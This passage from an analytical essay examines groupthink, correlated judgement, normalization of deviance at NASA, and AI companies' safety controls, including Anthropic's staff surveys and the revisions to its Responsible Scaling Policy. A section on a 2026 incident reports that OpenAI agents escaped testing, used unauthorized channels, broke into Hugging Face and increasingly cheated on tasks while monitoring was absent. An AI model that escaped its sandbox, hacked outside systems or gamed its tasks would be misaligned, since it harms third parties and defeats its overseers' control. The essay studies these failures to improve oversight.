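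Suppose the company assigns its 5,000 people at random to 1,000 teams of five. The chance that a given team has no concerned member is about 2.4% (0.476⁵), so about 24 teams would have none. When the company had 60 teams of five and 90% of its staff were concerned, the chance that any team had no concerned member was less than one in 1,000. Real companies probably have more such teams than random assignment would produce, because worried people tend to choose safety research while others go into sales and product work. A required test before release would apply to those 24 teams as well.

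## Groupthink and shared blind spots

A team whose members all fear AI can still miss a danger if they share a mistaken assumption about it. They may have read the same arguments, learned the same methods and hoped for the same test result. In the earlier example, a second tester halved the chance of missing a flaw only because the two testers' mistakes were unrelated, which is less likely among colleagues with so much in common.

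### Janis's account of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the term "groupthink" famous in 1972. It means the poor judgement that results when members of a group value agreement above testing their assumptions. Janis studied American foreign policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, to find what the disastrous ones had in common.

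Irving Janis thought the main condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members valued belonging to the group. Groupthink became more likely if the group had little contact with outsiders, its members had similar backgrounds and beliefs, or it had no orderly way of comparing options. A leader who announced a preference early also increased the risk, as did stress and a sense that no better plan was available. An AI company close to a release deadline could easily meet several of these conditions.

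Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think their group is invulnerable and inherently moral. They explain away warnings together and hold crude stereotypes of outsiders. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for unanimous agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who protect the group from unwelcome information. Belief in the group's own morality is a particular risk for a company whose staff joined to make AI safe. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its rivals, which resembles the stereotyping Janis described.

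A group affected by groupthink considers only a few options and ignores new information about the risks of its chosen plan, according to a critique of the theory in The Psychologist. Its members are so confident of success that they also make little use of experts and prepare no fallback.

Janis's remedies were mostly procedures. Leaders should hold back their own views at first and ask every member to raise objections. Separate groups should work on the same question, outside experts should challenge the members, and someone should act as devil's advocate. After reaching a decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. A company could turn most of these into formal controls by writing them into its rules. They can still become empty rituals, as George Ball's role as devil's advocate did.

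### What later tests found

Groupthink is widely known but has been tested relatively little. Writers have used it to explain decisions as different as Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Ford's launch of the Edsel, but *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Janis relied on case studies, and someone who already knows that a decision failed can probably find signs of excessive agreement in most of the meetings before it.

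Reviewers disagree about how much of the theory the evidence supports. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, examined historical cases and laboratory experiments and concluded that the research had considerable heuristic value, meaning that it was a useful source of ideas, not that the theory was proven. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results. *Beyond Fiasco* criticized the theory for concentrating on major disasters and ignoring later findings. Researchers also disagree about what "groupthink" means, and the critique in The Psychologist mentions at least four views.

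Carrie Leana's 1985 laboratory experiment gave mixed support to Janis's theory of groupthink. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives, as Janis expected. But members of less cohesive groups held back more information than members of cohesive ones, the opposite of what he predicted. Friendship among colleagues may therefore be less of a problem than a chief executive who states a preferred answer at the start of a meeting.

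### Why people ignore bad news together

*Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models why sensible people who have all seen the same bad news might ignore it together. Members of a joint project all receive the same news about it, which is good with probability *q* or bad with probability 1 − *q*. Each then decides whether to continue, at a cost *c*, or stop. Nobody has private information, so members are not copying colleagues who seem to know more.

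If everyone continues, each member eventually receives *θ*ᴴ after good news or *θ*ᴸ after bad news. A fraction *α* of this payoff depends on the member's own choice, and the remaining 1 − *α* depends on colleagues' choices. In a dangerous project *θ*ᴸ is negative, so continuing after bad news does harm.

People in the model also feel hope and dread while they wait for the outcome, and *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them. After bad news, a member can face it and stop, or put it out of mind and continue. Ignoring the news gives them some hope but means they act on a false belief. People who do this habitually get less hope from it, because they know that the good news they remember may really have been bad.

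Whether someone faces bad news also depends on how their colleagues react to it. The truth is fairly easy to bear if colleagues face it too, because they will then stop doing harm. But if they ignore it and carry on, anyone who faces the truth has to live with knowing what is coming. This makes ignorance more attractive, so denial spreads. Bénabou called this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

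His key condition is

(1 − *q*)(*θ*ᴴ − *θ*ᴸ) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*ᴸ).

The left-hand side is the comfort that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust good news, and the right-hand side is the harm that colleagues' denial does to each member. When the harm exceeds the lost comfort, the same group could, for a range of values of *s*, settle into either of two stable states, one where everyone faces bad news and one where everyone ignores it.

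For example, let *q* = 0.8, *θ*ᴴ = 1, *θ*ᴸ = −1 and *α* = 0.2. The condition holds, because 0.4 is less than 0.8. Suppose also that *c* = 0.1, *s* = 0.25, and putting the news out of mind takes almost no effort in itself. A member who has just received bad news can then expect the following payoffs.

| | Member faces the news | Member ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face the news | 0 | −0.05 |
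| Colleagues ignore it | −1.00 | −0.95 |

Each member of the group does best by doing whatever the others do. Everyone is far better off when the whole group faces the news, but nobody in a group of deniers gains by being the first to face it.

Denial is contagious only when it hurts other people. If *θ*ᴸ is positive, a colleague's excessive optimism makes the bad news less bad and so easier to accept. Bénabou used this to distinguish harmful groupthink from useful morale, such as a losing sports team's willingness to keep trying.

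His model predicts more denial in projects that use new and complex technology, usually pay well and carry a small chance of disaster, especially when members cannot easily escape the consequences. AI companies fit this description closely. Staff also tend to adopt the attitude of the leaders whose mistakes could hurt them most. If senior people at Anthropic worry more than junior ones, as Marks believes, junior staff may adopt their realism about AI in general, but they may also adopt an executive's optimism about a particular AI model.

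People who talk openly about extinction can still avoid more specific bad news, such as a failed test of their latest AI model. Bénabou also mentions a version of his groupthink model in which people care more about avoiding disappointment and suppress good news instead. He thought this "defensive pessimism" was less common, but it would fit some critics' view that AI researchers frighten one another.

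The evidence for motivated thinking is stronger for individuals than for groups. Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness and responded less to bad news than to good. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so it seems to depend on caring about the answer. He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and his account of how it spreads rests on theory and case studies.

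The model gives even well-meaning staff a reason to want formal controls. Once there is bad news, everyone may prefer not to hear it, including people who would have welcomed a warning beforehand. Bénabou therefore favoured protecting dissent in advance, through measures such as whistleblower laws and devil's advocates. An AI company's staff could commit themselves in the same way by adopting a hold point before they know which model it will delay.

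### How many opinions a group is worth

Even without denial, colleagues who think alike give a decision-maker less information than their number suggests. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity and their errors have the same variance, *σ*². Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the group's average error is then

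*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

The average of *k* independent people has an error variance of *σ*²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows that the group has the weight of

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people.

| Correlation between errors | Weight of 16 people | Weight of 100 people | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

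If the correlation between employees' errors is 0.5, asking 16 employees is about as informative as getting 1.9 independent opinions. Asking all 5,000 employees of the company would raise that number only to 2.0, while adding one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors to the original 16 would raise it to 2.9.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation at an AI company. Measuring it would require comparing insiders' answers with what turns out to be true. Comparing the answers only with one another isn't enough, since insiders can agree both when they are all right and when they all make the same mistake.

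### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic has used its staff's opinions to decide whether a model had reached a safety threshold. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company needed stronger safeguards, including a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic used automated tests to show that its models fell short of this threshold, but relied more on staff surveys as models began to pass those tests. It described the surveys in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

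| Model | Staff surveyed | Who thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, now or soon | Weight given to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | None | Supported test results that were mostly well below the threshold |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None | Helped decide a case in which test results were near the limit |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 5 at first, reported as none | Main basis for the decision |
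| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 5 | Supported an officer's overall judgement |

For Opus 4, Anthropic used a survey to ask whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic would consider this ruled out if fewer than half the participants said yes and their median estimate of the model's productivity boost was below 3x. It used the same rule for Opus 4.5, recruiting mostly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool, Claude Code, the most. Two of the 18 participants called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats, but Anthropic reported that none thought it had crossed the threshold.

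For the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic drew on a wider range of staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the software around the model would more likely than not make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model was already good enough. Anthropic then contacted the last two groups. It said that these five people had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

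Anthropic had reason to check those five, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, but it did not describe checking whether any of the 11 had misunderstood the question in the other direction. If two of them had imagined a harder threshold, nobody would have found out. The final count looks like an example of Janis's illusion of unanimity. However, Anthropic published the original split in the same document, which a group trying to hide disagreement would be unlikely to do.

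METR examined the survey because Anthropic also relied on it in a February report on catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticizes the answer options. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level at stake, and the label on the key question mentioned capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

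METR was also concerned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

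METR also doubted whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Most of a group can evidently make the same error. But these programmers overrated AI, and the same error among Anthropic's staff would have made the survey too cautious rather than too relaxed.

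METR still agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The staff's conclusion was therefore probably right, but METR needed outside evidence to be confident in it.

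Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down and other companies' systems were worse. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* also criticized Anthropic for relying on 16 people's opinions but credited it for admitting that the case was unclear. Anthropic called its argument more tenuous than for any earlier model. It prepared a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway as a precaution, which would have reduced the damage from a mistaken survey.

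By the time it assessed Mythos Preview, Anthropic had adopted a different threshold, based on whether a model could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. One of the 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. It described the results as consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz objected that the results did not rule out that it could.

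Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, with responses averaged as a geometric mean. If the median was similar, this result would have failed Anthropic's 2025 test, which required a median below three times. Anthropic argued that individual productivity is a poor measure of research progress, because experiments also need computing power, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity boost about ten times larger. This may well be correct, but to decide that the model was below the threshold, the company now relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who based it on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic admitted that this was hard to show to outsiders.

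In these surveys, staff judgement partly replaced a formal test. The threshold remained in the policy, but a model's score no longer determined whether the model had crossed it. Staff who feared AI might have been more willing to say yes, and a few did at first. But their fear could not correct an answer scale that treated 45% and zero as the same, or a decision to recheck only the worrying answers.

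### Whether open argument prevents groupthink

Defenders of Anthropic can reply that AI safety researchers are unusually argumentative. Hubinger kept his job after his public warning. A separate internal team reviews and criticizes the company's capability assessments before its leaders decide. Anthropic also gave METR non-public evidence and let it publish a review that rejected much of the company's reasoning. A group with severe groupthink, as Janis described it, would probably have done none of this.

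This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff simply repeat what their leaders want to hear. But argument mostly corrects mistakes that at least one participant can see. People who disagree loudly about how to align AI may never question an assumption that brought them all to the company.

A company could measure how much its staff's errors overlap. Before each major test, staff could privately predict the result as a percentage, and the company could later compare their predictions with the actual result. Suppose that individuals typically missed by 20 percentage points. If their errors were unrelated, the average prediction of 16 people would miss by only about 5 points. If it missed by 15 points instead, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.53, and the average would be slightly less accurate than that of two people with unrelated errors. Outsiders could make predictions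 from the same information to show whether working at the company made the shared error worse.

Other checks could detect pressure to conform. Anthropic could ask some staff for named answers and others for anonymous ones. A large difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that people were censoring themselves. The company could also randomly vary the wording of a survey, and follow up on a random sample of all answers rather than only the worrying ones. Or it could plant a serious flaw in a practice safety report and record how many reviewers noticed it and how many reported it. If Anthropic's culture of argument works as its defenders believe, most reviewers should report the flaw even when a senior colleague has already praised the report.

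## How safety-minded engineers come to accept warning signs

A reviewer who would report a flaw on first seeing it may stop worrying after it has appeared ten times without causing harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People notice a warning sign, study it, decide the risk is acceptable and carry on. If nothing goes wrong, they compare the next warning sign with the one they accepted last time instead of with the original standard. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest, so this could happen at a company whose staff sincerely fear a catastrophe.

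### How damage to the shuttle's seals became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A joint had failed in one of its two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made for NASA, the US space agency. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to hold in the burning gas, the second as a backup for the first. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the accident.

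The table shows the main stages. Field joints connected the segments of a booster, and nozzle joints connected the booster to its nozzle.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | First erosion of an O-ring, 0.053 inches deep, in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that some erosion might happen again |
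| January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Hot gas past several main rings, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A main nozzle ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | NASA put a constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| January 1986 (Challenger) | 31°F (−1°C) | A field joint failed | |

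Engineers usually had an explanation for the damage and some evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it. After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%.

When a nozzle ring eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum in 1985, engineers concluded that it had never been able to seal and that the pressure in the prelaunch leak test had been too low to reveal this. They decided to raise the pressure. But both organizations knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the protective putty, and that gas passing through them eroded the rings. The share of flights with nozzle damage had already risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier pressure increase, and it reached 88% at the new pressure.

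### Sincere people following procedure

In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how the pattern of damage misled the engineers. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced them that they had solved the problem. Some of the worst damage happened in such unusual conditions that they didn't expect it again. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

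NASA halted flights for faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. The O-ring problem was ambiguous, though, and the shuttle seemed to be surviving it. Staff also believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules.

The official record mostly supports this account. The Presidential Commission found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that NASA had followed its flight readiness process "in a procedural sense". However, the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not report the 1985 launch constraint to higher management, as NASA's rules required. Marshall's managers also reviewed an 18-page analysis that mentioned the danger of cold weather, but it was reduced to a single chart for the top review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

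Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, could both impose and waive the launch constraint, so it was not a true hold point. NASA lacked an independent stop authority, meaning someone who can halt work and does not answer to those under pressure to ship or, in this case, to launch.

Even the engineers who most feared a disaster had partly accepted the new baseline. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice president of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight if the company did not act immediately. On the night before the Challenger launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in the cold, and Thiokol recommended a delay before its managers reversed that advice. Yet Boisjoly later testified that he had been comfortable with flights in conditions within past experience. Thiokol first proposed a lower limit of 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier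 flight, which had returned with badly damaged seals.

In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a reliable backup and recorded that a leak could cause "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". Managers at NASA and Thiokol still kept treating the backup as sound in all but exceptional cases. They too knew how terrible a failure would be, but they did not think it was likely. AI staff could make the same mistake if they expect the catastrophe to come from some later model.

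### What 24 safe flights could prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If each flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

So at 95% confidence, the record still allowed a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman reported that NASA estimates of the risk of disaster on each flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers', so the run of successes gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate. To establish a rate as low as theirs at 95% confidence, NASA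 would have needed about 300,000 flights without a disaster.

Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack is evidence that the engineers don't understand the bridge, even though it is still standing.

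He likened the decision to keep flying to Russian roulette. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan objected that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because analysis and successful flights had convinced people that flying was safe. Both can be right, because people can take that kind of risk without believing they are doing so.

O-ring damage on earlier flights revealed much more about the risk than their safe landings did. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. Among all the flights whose boosters NASA recovered, field joints were damaged on all four launched at 63°F or below and on three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the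 seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250.

This pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Anyone who also counted nozzle damage would have found problems on ten of the 19 warmer flights, and the corresponding chance would have been about 1 in 9. But Thiokol also had a 1985 laboratory result in which a compressed O-ring at 50°F failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. A rule requiring someone to analyse the full flight record before a launch outside the tested range would have given managers two reasons to wait, the flight pattern and the laboratory result.

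AI companies can learn even less from a run of successes, because each new model differs from the last. Even if ten releases were identical and none caused a disaster, the same calculation would still allow a risk of up to 26% per release. A more capable model could be more dangerous than any of those ten.

### How NASA repeated the mistake

After Challenger, NASA tightened its reviews, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety office. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more astronauts, after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually stopped treating it as a threat. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

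Vaughan attributes the repetition partly to controls weaker than those the Challenger commission had asked for. The commission wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but each NASA centre kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff and shifted more of their work to contractors. Meanwhile, successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was a proven vehicle rather than an experimental one.

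The Columbia investigators found that many of the accident's causes were the same as Challenger's, although many people at NASA thought the agency had changed so much since Challenger that the two accidents had nothing in common. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* explains that she worked on the investigators' report and wrote one of its chapters, so their agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. The investigators also blamed an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules, which makes Columbia a less clear-cut example than Challenger of people going wrong while following procedure.

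The loss of Columbia after Challenger complicates the arguments both for and against substituting staff belief for formal controls. Knowing how seven colleagues had died on Challenger did not keep NASA's staff alert through the 17 years before Columbia. But NASA also had formal controls throughout, including a readiness review that was open to all and designed to be adversarial. The reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, so each review tended to confirm what those teams had already decided.

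### Whether AI companies are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same process threatens AI companies. It draws four mechanisms from research on organizational failure and illustrates them with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | Proposed counterpart in AI |
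|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | After repeated launch delays, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe | Competition puts the burden of proof on people who want to wait |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
| Structural secrecy, in which the division of work keeps information from those who need it | Known problems at Three Mile Island never reached people who could act on them | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on a release |
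| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The first three comparisons are plausible, though the evidence for them is mostly public complaints by former employees and general research on competition. The fourth seems less apt, because AI companies never had strong independent oversight that could erode. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic announced this autumn are a step towards more independent oversight.

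Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and others of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. It found evidence of these dynamics in every industry, so NASA is unlikely to have been unusual. But the review collected studies that had applied the concept of normalized deviance, so it can't show how many organizations avoid the problem. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in using the three disasters, which illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

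The paper lists other weaknesses in its own argument. Full evidence of drift usually appears only after a disaster, and anomalies in an AI model are harder to measure than erosion in a rubber ring. The AI safety community is also much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't prevent drift if the structures that cause it remain, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

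People may also be aware of the wrong danger. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that concern about hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how risks arise in the complex systems people are building now. This is probably too dismissive, since someone can worry about both, but a researcher preoccupied with superintelligence might well find an odd result in today's test too minor to report.

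To distinguish drift from learning, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. Changes that reflect learning should follow new safety findings, while changes that reflect drift should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the wording more permissive over time. Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy would be an obvious place to start.

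This is a sensible test, but timing alone may be weak evidence of what caused a policy change. If rivals released a major model every month, every policy change would come within a month of a release, whatever its cause. Researchers would need to decide in advance which events counted and how soon afterwards a change had to follow. They would also need to judge whether the stated reason for a change was good.

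Anthropic's staff surveys show how difficult that judgement can be. By the time staff estimates for Mythos Preview passed the productivity limit Anthropic had used in 2025, the company had adopted a different threshold. This resembles NASA's habit of revising limits after they had been exceeded. But Anthropic had a reasonable argument for giving individual productivity less weight, so the change could equally reflect learning. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if Anthropic had published the argument before the survey.

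### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI has described the incident in enough detail to look for drift. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the first signs appeared weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

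The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had got out again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later an alert prompted the investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's agents.

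The failure to pass on the May observations looks more like ordinary error than drift, because the leaders could not have come to accept a warning they hadn't properly heard. The failure does fit Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy, since one part of the company had information that another part needed. In August OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

Restarting the tests is closer to what happened at NASA, because staff found a problem, fixed the part they understood and carried on before they understood the rest. But this happened once, over a few days, whereas NASA accepted O-ring damage repeatedly for years. The restart is therefore better evidence of how drift could begin than of drift that had already begun.

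The lack of monitoring is harder to classify. OpenAI already used automated systems to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not use them on these tests. It also left off some of the safeguards it gives public models, for the legitimate purpose of measuring what the models could do. The missing monitors could have been an oversight, but two employees had reportedly warned executives about the monitoring months earlier. If that report is accurate, the company knowingly accepted the gap under pressure to release, which is much closer to drift.

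OpenAI also knew that its models sometimes cheated on tasks, and it regularly corrected the cheating it found. It later found that more complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the break-in. NASA's engineers had measured the growing O-ring damage and accepted it, whereas OpenAI seems to have missed the rise in complex cheating until after the incident, so its main failure was not looking closely enough. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as proof that their concern is no longer hypothetical. It does prove that an AI company can miss serious warnings, but there is less evidence that OpenAI's staff had come to regard those warnings as normal.

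OpenAI's response is the clearest example of learning. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its more capable models use tools. People responding to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. The changes also followed a safety failure rather than a rival's release, which is a sign of learning under the proposed test.

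The new rule could still weaken after a long period without a real incident. If one severe alert in 200 is real, there is about a 61% chance that the first 100 are all false, and by then responders might be dismissing alarms out of habit. OpenAI could guard against this by planting realistic test alarms and recording how often responders miss them. It also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Mulloy was able to waive his own launch constraint, so OpenAI should have restarts approved by someone who does not answer to the team waiting for the results.

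## Safety commitments that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's leaders have more power over their Responsible Scaling Policy than Lawrence Mulloy had over his launch constraint at NASA, because they can also propose changes to the rules. People who sincerely feared AI wrote the policy, worked under it for more than two years and then withdrew its strictest promise. Its history is the best available example of a formal safety control managed by people who believe in AI risk.

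### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy consisted mainly of if-then rules linking capability thresholds to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which includes better protection against model theft and filters against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons.

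Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On paper, this required the whole company to wait at each threshold until the safeguards were ready.

A footnote in the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle,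 though few readers seem to have noticed the footnote.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's main argument was that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

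The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved protection against model theft by governments from the first group to the second. It also removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which it had been using staff surveys to assess, and the requirement to write a case about harmful goals once a model crossed that threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had written that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

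Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to one awkward test result, although the timing looks bad. The change did spare Anthropic from having to decide whether its next model had crossed the old line.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, regardless of what its competitors do. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

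The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its overall view of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met at least one goal almost three months early, in October 2026, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

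Anthropic also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors are strict or it is well ahead.

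Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The table is based on the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the policy texts.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full assessments instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
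| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment | Risk Reports and a public Roadmap |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as crossing the AI research threshold | |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons requires AI that can replace scarce specialists, not just help significantly | It covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
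| 3.4, July 2026 | A harder test for the AI research threshold | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Barkett and colleagues test for drift by checking whether such changes follow safety findings or competitive events, and whether the wording grows more permissive. By that test, the record is mixed. Seven of the eight revisions loosened something, and six tightened something. Since the start of 2026, most of the tightening has concerned what Anthropic must disclose or let others review, while most of the loosening has concerned when it must act.

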